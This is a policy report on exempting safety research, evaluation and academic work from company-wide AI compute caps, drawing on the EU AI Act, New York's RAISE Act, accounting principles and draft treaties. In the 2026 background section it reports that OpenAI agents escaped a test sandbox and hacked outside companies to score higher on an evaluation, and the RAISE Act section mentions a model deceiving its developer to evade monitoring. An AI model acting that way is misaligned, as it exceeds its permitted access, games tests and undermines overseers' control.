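# Exempting safety, evaluation and academic research from company-wide AI compute budgets

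## Compute budgets and the three kinds of work that might be exempt

A company-wide compute budget limits how much computing power an AI developer may use to make AI more capable, across all its projects and over a set period. It is one of several proposals for "pacing" AI, which means choosing how fast the most advanced systems improve instead of leaving the speed to competition. Computing power, or compute, is a natural thing to limit because AI progress depends heavily on it and auditors can count the physical chips that supply it. But safety researchers' experiments and tests of what a new model can do run on the same chips, so whoever writes a budget has to decide whether that work counts. Safety research, evaluation and academic research are the three kinds of work that might be exempt, meaning that their compute would not count toward the budget.

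### How to measure compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication, and the total FLOP in a training run measures its size. A common rule of thumb for language models is that this total equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

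A company's total compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Chips differ in speed, so *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes converting all of them into "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. GPU-hours can be converted to FLOP only roughly. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, one GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the 7-billion-parameter model takes some 29,000 GPU-hours, or 19 days on 64 chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or a month on 100,000 chips.

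### What developers use it for

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. Post-training then modifies the model, partly through fine-tuning on examples of good answers. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

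When European legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. By 2025 this was changing. Epoch AI's example is OpenAI's o1, which the company probably made by adding reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that this extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has not published the figures. Together with longer reasoning on each question, the extra training raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 48% to 77%.

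Developers also spend compute on experiments, which are trial runs to find better algorithms, data and settings. Most of these runs produce no model that anyone will use. Developers spend compute on inference too, which means running an existing model, either externally for customers or internally for the company's own use. Larsen and Dean count as internal inference evaluations, AI agents that write the company's code, and the problem attempts used in reinforcement learning. An hour of internal inference may therefore be a safety test or a step in building the next model.

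Larsen and Dean give a made-up example of a company's compute accounts. Capability research, which makes AI systems more capable or makes their capabilities cheaper, takes 64% of compute. Serving customers takes 19%, and research with minimal effect on capability takes 4%.

### A limit on the total, not on one run

Legislators have mostly used compute differently, as a per-run threshold that triggers a rule once a single training run passes a certain size. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that an amendment added a second condition, a compute cost of at least $100 million.

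A threshold of this kind determines which models need scrutiny, but it doesn't limit a developer's total compute. A company could run a thousand experiments of 10²³ FLOP each, using 10²⁶ FLOP in all, without any single experiment coming near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, would almost certainly have fallen below California's threshold, though it could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

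Ball and Ramakrishnan also list uses of compute that are hard to assign to any model, such as generating artificial training data, repeating part of a run after a crash, or trying an experimental technique that fails. They would rather regulate at the level of the company, for example by covering those whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. That threshold would only determine which companies the rules cover, whereas a budget also limits how much those companies may spend.

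A compute budget avoids several of the counting problems, because every GPU-hour counts regardless of which model it was used for. But limiting only capability research creates a new problem, because someone has to decide what each job was for.

The budgets are deliberately broad. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a rule which only delays training runs lets better algorithms accumulate in the meantime. The developer can use this "software overhang" as soon as the next run starts, and a foreign rival can steal it before then. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks, while research continues as usual, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the forecasting model of one group,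 which favours caps on research compute. Lifland thinks the figure is a little too low, but even a delay five times as long would be only 10 to 15 days.

Safety work consists largely of small runs, experiments and inference. Nearly all of it falls below a per-run threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it needs no exemption there. But a company-wide budget on research compute covers it unless the rules exempt it.

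### The three candidates

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to reduce the harm they can do. For example, a safety team might want to know whether training a model to flatter users also makes it misreport its own work. The team takes a finished model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tunes a copy on 100 million tokens of flattering conversation, and compares the copy with the original on coding tasks. By the rule of thumb, the fine-tuning takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 30 GPU-hours, which is less than a two-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A real project would repeat the fine-tuning with many variations, and some safety research is much bigger. Even the small experiment is plainly training, though, and it uses the same tools that a capability team uses.

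Evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, without changing the model. Before a release, a developer might have the model attempt 500 simulated break-ins into computer systems, 20 times each, at a million tokens per attempt. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, so with 100 billion parameters the whole test would use 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly fifty times the compute of the flattery experiment. None of this would count toward a threshold on training compute, because the test involves no training.

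The university case might be a group that trains the 7-billion-parameter model described above from scratch to study how the order of the training data affects what a model remembers, and publishes everything. The 29,000 GPU-hours are a serious expense for a university department, but they amount to about 1/2,400 of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The results may well help anyone who trains models, so on most definitions this is capability research.

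The flattery experiment and the break-in test would be exempt by activity, meaning that the type of work qualifies regardless of who does it. The university run would be exempt by institution, meaning that any work the university does qualifies. Existing law has versions of both. The EU AI Act, for example, excludes models that developers build solely for scientific research. An exemption by activity requires a judgement about each project, which the company's own staff make first. An exemption by institution requires only a check of who is doing the work, though that may not be enough when a professor uses a company's chips or a company pays for a university project. A limit on companies does not apply to universities. The academic exemption matters if the budget extends to every organisation with enough chips, or if academic work uses company compute.

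### The dilemma

Suppose a law capped research at 15% of a company's compute. The company in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example uses 4% of its compute for safety research and 64% for capability research. If the cap includes safety research, keeping it at 4% uses more than a quarter of the allowance, up from about 6% of research compute before the cap. Safety projects then compete for scarce chips with capability projects, which bring in the revenue. Exempting safety research removes that competition, but it gives a manager who wants one more capability experiment a reason to file it under safety. If 3% of the company's compute is shifted this way, actual capability research reaches 18%, a fifth more than the law allows. Reporting capability research under an exempt category is called relabelling, and it can happen through generous classification as well as deliberate misreporting, because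 many projects serve both purposes.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that makes a cap slow AI progress, that companies cannot escape by redescribing their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting all of a company's work would meet these conditions, but they prefer to leave some work out, partly so that companies can put the remaining compute into safety. Westover and Sheffield would consider giving up the exemption for narrow safety work if auditors found the line too hard to draw. How much weight an exemption deserves against enforceability depends on how companies use compute and how well outsiders can check.

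### How the question became practical in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The incident complicates the view that evaluation is harmless.

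An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week later. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 names from the leading developers and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

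The letter left open what pacing would involve, and limits on how companies use compute were among the first proposals. In early August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could require companies to use, say, at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. A minimum share like this obliges a company to do safety work, whereas an exemption only permits it. The proposal also reflects some concern that companies would relabel capability research as safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of whatever they did with the safety share, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to tell the two apart.

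In September, politicians and company leaders discussed pacing AI development but did not address compute budgets. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among democracies, then seeking agreement worldwide.

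Detailed budget proposals followed in November. Lifland argued that nearly any form of pacing should be based on regular, externally audited reports of how each company divides its compute. A week later Larsen and Dean proposed capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimated that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway phase in which AI improves AI, by about a year. Safety research would be exempt. Because the cap is a share of compute, the allowance would grow whenever the company bought more chips. The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepted that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure but thought them "fairly easy to game".

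*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead sets out principles for legislation that include a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself. In the passage that Lifland quotes, this is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build later ones. Anthropic itself adopted an experimental 14-day wait and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Neither step limits how much compute the company may use for research. As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have a company-wide compute budget in force, so there is no working exemption to study.

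## What laws, accounting rules and treaty drafts exempt

No compute budget is in force, so anyone drafting an exemption has to borrow from texts written for other purposes. The EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on the developers of certain models and exempt some researchers from them. Proposed accounting rules define which operations count toward a model's compute total, and draft treaties would ban large training runs or require licenses for them, with some exceptions. None of these texts limits a company's total compute. A clause that works well in its original setting can therefore have a quite different effect in a budget, and one of these clauses would exempt nearly everything the budget is meant to limit.

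### Research before release in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the Act's research exclusions. Paragraph 6 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Paragraph 8 more broadly excludes any research, testing or development activity on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, although other EU law still applies and the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. A later amendment rewrote other parts of the article, but the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows no change to either paragraph.

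Paragraph 6 exempts a university's model from the Act for as long as researchers use it, if its only purpose is science. Paragraph 8 also exempts a company's model, whatever its purpose, but only until release. *Recital 25* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that the Act should not apply to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" until the product reaches the market or enters service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page also mentions prototyping.

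That rule makes sense in a law about products, since an unreleased model has no customers to protect. It would defeat the purpose of a compute budget, because capability research is mostly development work on models that a company has not released. If legislators copied paragraph 8 into a budget, the hypothetical company in Larsen and Dean's example could exempt most or all of the 64% of its compute that the budget is meant to limit.

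Paragraph 6 is closer to what a budget needs, but its exemption depends on the purpose of the model, and safety researchers mostly work on models that a company built to sell. In the flattery experiment, the fine-tuned copy exists only for research and might qualify. The original model doesn't qualify, and half of the comparison runs on it. A budget would do better to base the exemption on the purpose of each job, although that means judging purpose thousands of times instead of once per model.

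The Act is also unclear about when the research phase ends. It defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the developer's own use, so a company that gives its staff an unreleased coding agent may have put a system into service, even though no customer has seen it. This is debatable, because the definition refers to AI systems and not to models, and because the company could describe the internal use as testing. The same ambiguity matters for compute budgets, because internal use of new models is one of the main ways AI speeds up AI research.

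Under a later sentence of the same recital (artificialintelligenceact.eu), any AI system that researchers use remains subject to the Act unless developers built it solely for science. So a commercial coding agent does not become exempt because a scientist is using it. Compute budgets raise the same question. If a safety team has agents write its experiment code, the agents' GPU-hours could count as safety research, since they serve a safety project, or as ordinary internal inference, since the same agents do the same work for everyone else.

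### How the Commission counts compute

The Act does use compute, but only to classify models. It presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses a systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

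The Commission's working paper set the lower threshold at 10²² FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. According to a footnote in the final guidelines, the Commission raised it to 10²³ FLOP because several of its example models below that level were trained purely for research by academic groups, research non-profits and other non-commercial actors. The Commission decided that these models were not representative of what the Act should cover.

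The higher final line in effect exempts academic research without having to define "academic". The university run described earlier, at 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, is above the draft line and below the final one. A company that trains a model of the same size is also exempt, which is tolerable in a rule about single models. In a company-wide budget, the same exemption would let a company leave out large numbers of small runs, as per-run thresholds already do. A budget could use the Commission's method only if the line applied to an organisation's total compute.

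The guidelines also let developers estimate training compute by any method accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. One method tracks how long the chips ran, and another calculates the number of operations from the model's architecture. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. This hardly matters for sorting models. But a 30% tolerance on a 15% cap is 4.5 percentage points, more than the 4% that Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company uses for safety research, so an auditor could not tell whether the company had relabelled anything.

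The Commission also counts compute broadly for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can be much better than its own training compute would suggest. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the original model's compute counts toward the distilled model's total, and that the same holds for versions compressed to run on fewer resources.

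### New York and California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

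The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), the current text, contains two research exemptions from the entire Act. The first covers accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. The second covers Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions with shared computing facilities, and an institute defined in another statute. The academic research condition applies only to the universities, so Empire AI is exempt whatever it does. The National Law Review described the university exemption as subject to a further condition, but the enacted section contains none.

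The exemption covers only universities in New York, but the Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated there. A Boston university whose model runs on a server in Albany is therefore not exempt. This has little practical effect at present, because the Act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a university training run uses. The clause has not limited the state's enforcement so far, and it offers no evidence of how a university exemption would work in a compute budget that universities could exceed.

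The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives evaluation two smaller exemptions in its definitions. A developer that gives a third party access to a model mainly for the third party to develop or evaluate it has not "deployed" the model, so that access does not trigger the duty to publish a transparency report. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring creates a reportable incident only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Without the exception for evaluations, a developer would have to report its own successful tests. Both provisions remove a penalty for testing without giving the tester extra compute or a reason to label other work as a test.

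Safety work inside a company gets no such treatment. The 10²⁶ total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests counts like any other training. The Act also covers research use before release, which the EU excludes. The largest developers must assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and normally send the state a summary every three months.

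Most of the New York Act's duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The National Law Review reports that New York took this test from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53 has no separate clause for universities. Many private research universities, especially those with hospitals, take in far more than $500 million a year, so the revenue test alone would not exclude them. They fall outside the California law because they use too little compute.

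### Counting everything except work that only reduces risk

The laws leave much of the compute accounting unspecified. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for deciding what counts toward a model's total. The principles are meant for thresholds on single projects, but two of them are exemptions and a third provides most of the safeguards.

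Casper and colleagues start from the principle that a developer should count all the technical work upstream of the finished system, including preparing the data and training teacher models. They would even count multiplications by zero, which some training methods produce in large numbers and chips still carry out. To illustrate the danger of a narrower count, they cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training budget was widely quoted as $6 million. DeepSeek had produced it partly by distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million did not include the cost of training R1.

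The Commission's draft guidelines and a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had earlier taken a narrower view in places of what to count. Casper and colleagues agree with the Forum that resources anyone can download should not count. They agree with the Commission that data curation and teacher models should, whereas the Forum's method would let a developer train on a teacher model's outputs without counting the teacher.

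Casper and colleagues also reject leaving out "recomputations and discarded branches", which the earlier guidance had recommended, because they think such exclusions would hide substantial parts of the development process. Recomputation means carrying out the same operations more than once, and a discarded branch is a line of training that the developer abandons. Suppose a company starts five versions of a training run, spends 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on each, and keeps the best one. If discarded branches don't count, the model's total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves out four-fifths of the 10²⁶ FLOP the company used. A threshold meant to track one model's capabilities might reasonably ignore the four abandoned versions, on the grounds that they add nothing to the capabilities of the fifth. That reasoning doesn't apply to a budget for capability research, because the company learned which version was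 best by training all five, and the budget is meant to limit this sort of learning.

The first of the two exemptions is for open resources. If a developer builds on a model or dataset that anyone can get for free, the compute behind it does not count, because records for such resources are often poor and everyone has access to them anyway. Casper and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by training most of a model, releasing that part openly, and then continuing from its own release with the count back at zero. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released recently, for example within the six months before the new project began. They also define a developer to include several legal entities in formal partnership, so that partners can't split the total by passing an open model between them.

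The second exemption, for safety, lets developers leave out work they do only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable. Examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. The exemption depends on effect as well as purpose, so it is stricter than the EU's paragraph 6, which depends only on purpose. Work that has another purpose or also improves capability counts in full. The simulated break-ins described earlier would probably qualify, and the flattery experiment would qualify if the developer could show that it had no effect on capability. The university run would not, because it was not done to reduce a risk.

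Casper and colleagues acknowledge that safety work is hard to separate from capability work and that "safetywashing", or presenting capability work as safety work, is common. They would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to write an auditable justification for each exempt activity. The justifications would go into an itemised report with an entry for every distinct piece of data curation, training or testing. Each entry would describe the activity and its purpose, show the calculation and its result, and explain any estimates, any use of open resources and any claim that the work only reduces risk. A developer could use estimates when it cannot get exact figures, for instance when it queries another company's model.

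Companies would have a much stronger incentive to claim exemptions under a company-wide budget than under a per-model threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, leaving out something as small as the flattery experiment changes nothing, so few companies would bother to claim the exemption, and even fewer would cheat to get it. If all research were under a tight cap, companies would have reason to argue about every borderline project. There would also be more entries to classify, because the budget would cover everything a company's researchers do in a year instead of only the activities behind one model.

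In their remaining two principles, Casper and colleagues address separate thresholds and regular revision. They want separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, it can pay people to write text, which takes no compute, or generate text more cheaply with a model, which takes a lot. A company with a tight compute budget could also buy data or model outputs from an outside supplier, which a limit on spending would catch but a limit on GPU-hours would miss. They also want regulators to revise the thresholds and standards regularly, for example every three or six months. A list of exempt activities would also need regular revision, since a method that only reduces risk today may turn out to have other uses.

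### Draft treaties and their carve-outs

The strictest text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of models that already existed when it came into force to 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need prior approval, and smaller ones would need none.

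The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters by a search or learning method, including fine-tuning and large searches over training settings. A single flattery experiment, at 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is far below the lowest threshold. But if inspectors treated many variations of the experiment as one large search, about 240 variations would be enough to require approval. The simulated break-ins remain outside such limits.

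The university run fares worst under the draft. At 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, it needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the facility, and the group must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and a study of how the order of training data affects memory might well involve one that is not on it. The 64 chips would also have to be in a monitored facility, because the draft prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at their full rated speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. The draft allows for less intrusive inspections at military and intelligence sites but makes no similar allowance for universities.

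The only clause for exceptions lets the coalition's technical body authorise carve-outs for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that its director considers safe. A carve-out can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Alignment research is not on the list, though the director could add it. The United States and China could each veto any carve-out. A laboratory could therefore rely on this exemption only after receiving permission, whereas the EU and New York exemptions apply automatically to anyone who meets their terms.

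Scher and colleagues also assign evaluation to the authority itself. The technical body may require tests of any model from a declared training run, and its officials carry them out at its own facilities or on monitored clusters. The results help it decide whether the compute limits are still low enough. Companies may still test their own models, but the scheme doesn't depend on those tests, so a company would gain little by relabelling other work as testing.

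Besides limiting compute, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on decentralised training and better AI chips. Countries would have to ban the most dangerous research outright and monitor the rest. The draft covers research because better methods make up for less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. They add that the transformer architecture behind today's language models alone cut that requirement by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at that rate.

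These restrictions apply to everyone. The ban on helping with prohibited research covers funding, supervising, teaching and publishing it, activities that make up most of a university's work. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling stays legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A safety team that trains models would be an obvious place for such an auditor.

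Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving alignment problems. But those researchers get no compute above the ordinary limits unless the technical body grants it. They can freely continue small experiments and work on existing models, which may be enough for much of the field but not for anyone who needs to study training at large scale.

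Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. Besides Scher and colleagues' plan, these are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Two of them also limit the speed of a computing cluster, measured in FLOP per second, of which a single H100 chip reaches about 10¹⁵.

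| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on a cluster's speed | The university run (4.2 × 10²² FLOP on 64 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | needs approval and a monitored site |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | below the limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ | below all limits |
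| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ | below all limits |

Higher training limits reduce the need for exemptions. But the limits on computing speed apply to a cluster whatever it is used for, so an evaluation team that wants more than about 100 H100s under Miotti's plan, or about 1,000 under Aguirre's, needs a licensed facility even if it never trains anything.

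Miotti's plan also requires a licence, regardless of the amount of compute, for modifying an existing model in a way that increases its capabilities. Fine-tuning a model to write better code would presumably need this licence, while fine-tuning it to refuse dangerous requests would not. The exemption therefore depends on the effect of the work, which can be hard to judge before the work is done.

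Koopmanschap and Barten sort the plans by how they would detect violations, using categories such as inspections, chip registries and satellite surveillance. None of the categories is for research exemptions. In their comparison, Scher's, Miotti's and Aguirre's plans all include approval by an authority before training. Under such plans, an official can approve a safety project without a general exemption. An annual budget of GPU-hours has no approval step, so its exemptions have to be written into the rules.

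### Who counts as a university

An exemption by institution looks easier to administer than any of this, since an auditor would mainly check who is doing the work, but New York's clause makes the activity matter too. It covers accredited universities "to the extent" that they do academic research. The Act does not define "accredited" or "academic research". Accreditation is a matter of record, but "academic" could mean that the researchers publish, that no company pays, that students take part, or that a professor is in charge. The Commission's footnote is broader and includes research non-profits. Independent alignment groups would welcome that, but OpenAI also began as a research non-profit, so a rule of this kind would have to specify when an organization stops qualifying.

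Company-sponsored laboratories are the most important case, because sponsorship is common. A developer might pay for a university cluster and a team of doctoral students, and receive the results six months before publication. The university is exempt, and the research is academic by most meanings of the word. New York's rule on affiliates would not cover this arrangement, because it depends on one party controlling the other, and a sponsor does not control a university. However, the Act defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, and a state lawyer could argue that a sponsor and its laboratory are such a group. Under Casper and colleagues' definition, entities in formal partnership are a single developer, so the compute would count. A budget that adopted this definition would prevent developers from avoiding the limit through sponsorship, but they would presumably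 sponsor fewer university projects, since each one would use up part of their allowance.

Many AI professors spend part of the week at a company, and ownership of the chips is a workable test of whether their experiments are exempt. New York exempts institutions and not individuals, so an experiment that a professor runs on the company's chips still counts as the company's compute. The test works less well when the professor uses the university's cluster to try out an idea that came up at the company, because no GPU-hours show up in the company's accounts. An auditor would need to know what the experiment was about and where the results went, and an exemption by institution was supposed to avoid such judgements about individual projects. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by having governments keep track of researchers wherever they work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have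 about 5,000 technical staff, so the task is not hopeless, but it is far more intrusive than an audit of chips.

Members of a university group might train a model under the exemption and found a company a year later to sell it. The EU's approach handles this well because the research exclusions end when the company puts the model on the market, and the model's full cumulative compute then determines the company's duties. The outcome is less certain in New York, where a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A spin-off that only sells access to an inherited model has arguably done neither. If it fine-tunes the model, the original run counts toward the model's total compute, but most of the duties still wouldn't apply until the company exceeded $500 million in revenue.

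When a company spins off from a university, the compute used to train its model has never been charged to any budget. Casper and colleagues' principles could fix this, because developers must count what they purchase as well as what they do themselves. A company that bought the spin-off would therefore have to charge the original training run to its own budget. This would not work if the university had already released the model openly, because developers do not have to count open resources and the six-month rule applies only to a developer's own releases. A budget probably could not close this gap without penalising open publication, which is much of the reason for exempting universities.

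The alternative is to exempt any organisation whose total compute is small, whether or not it is academic, as the Commission in effect did for single models. Sponsorship, appointments and spin-offs would then matter only if a company used them to spread its work over many small organisations, and a rule on partnerships could deal with the more obvious cases. But an authority can add up the compute of small organisations only if it can find them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier for identifying data centres in satellite images found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100s, and missed every facility below that. The smallest one it missed was a university cluster.

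A size limit would also have to fall over time to hold capability constant. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, then in four years a run of 4.2 × 10²² FLOP will achieve what takes about 3.4 × 10²⁴ today, which is more than three times the threshold for Scher and colleagues' outright ban. Within a few years, the limit would be low enough to restrict the university groups that the exemption was meant to protect.

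## Where the line between safety and capability research can be drawn

Rules that exempt universities or small organisations don't cover a safety team inside a large AI company. That team's compute can only be exempted by activity, so the rules have to specify which activities qualify. Westover and Sheffield published a detailed attempt at this on November 17, 2026, and Larsen and Dean published another the same day. Both start from capability research, which the budget limits, and then work out what a company may leave out of the count.

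### What a definition has to achieve

Under Westover and Sheffield's three criteria, a cap should slow AI progress, resist relabelling and be one that experts apply consistently. Experts are consistent if they mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

Experts can agree on whether a project is interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, even though they may argue for years about whether such research speeds up AI progress. However, it is often easy to move work into a category that everyone can recognise. "Anything the alignment team does" is a very clear definition, but a company could get around it by transferring staff to that team. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended to California's working group on frontier models that definitions track risk and resist circumvention. It also suggested pairing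 compute thresholds with carve-outs and exemptions.

Westover and Sheffield think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to match real effects exactly, so they decide in advance which mistakes to accept. They would much rather count work that does nothing for AI progress than exempt work that speeds it up. Consider a company with a million H100-equivalents, which supply about 8.8 billion GPU-hours a year. A 15% cap allows 1.3 billion of these for capability research. If an auditor wrongly counts a safety project of 50 million GPU-hours, the company loses about 4% of its allowance, and it gains as much if the auditor wrongly exempts a capability project of that size. But the company will complain only about the mistake that hurts it, and it can take advantage of the wrong exemption by running more capability work under it the next year. Their preference is therefore reasonable, although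 it puts safety researchers at a disadvantage.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, whichever way the definition classifies them. Ten thousand flattery experiments, at 30 GPU-hours each, would use about 0.02% of that company's allowance, so an auditor could skip them all. This works only if the auditor looks at kinds of activity rather than single jobs. One capability experiment of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of the allowance, but a thousand of them would use more than 5% of it. Some experiments that use very little compute do lead to important discoveries, but a compute budget can't do much to limit them, however it classifies them, because they would use hardly any of the allowance.

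Westover and Sheffield leave work such as "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" out of the count. They also want to preserve outside access to models, because it spreads power and lets the public learn what the models can do.

Much depends on what "narrow" means. In the ordinary sense of the word, a safety project is narrow if its results have little use beyond safety. The flattery experiment is probably narrow. Training a coding agent to admit when it hasn't finished a task is harder to classify, because customers would pay for that too. In product work, adapting a model to one hospital's forms looks narrow, but making it better at long office tasks in general does not.

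If these lines proved too hard to draw, Westover and Sheffield would consider counting narrow product development against the budget, either alone or together with narrow safety work. Giving up the safety exemption would be a large concession, because their argument about outside access would then be their only reason not to count everything.

### Work that helps both safety and capability

Larsen and Dean apply a broader rule to mixed projects, counting compute as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if the work also helps safety. The core examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Compute for serving customers normally doesn't count, but if a company trains on its customers' conversations, or on paraphrases of them, the compute used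 for those conversations does. In the example company, this adds 2 percentage points to the 64% for capability research. Any research that doesn't qualify as having minimal effects on capability also counts as capability research by default.

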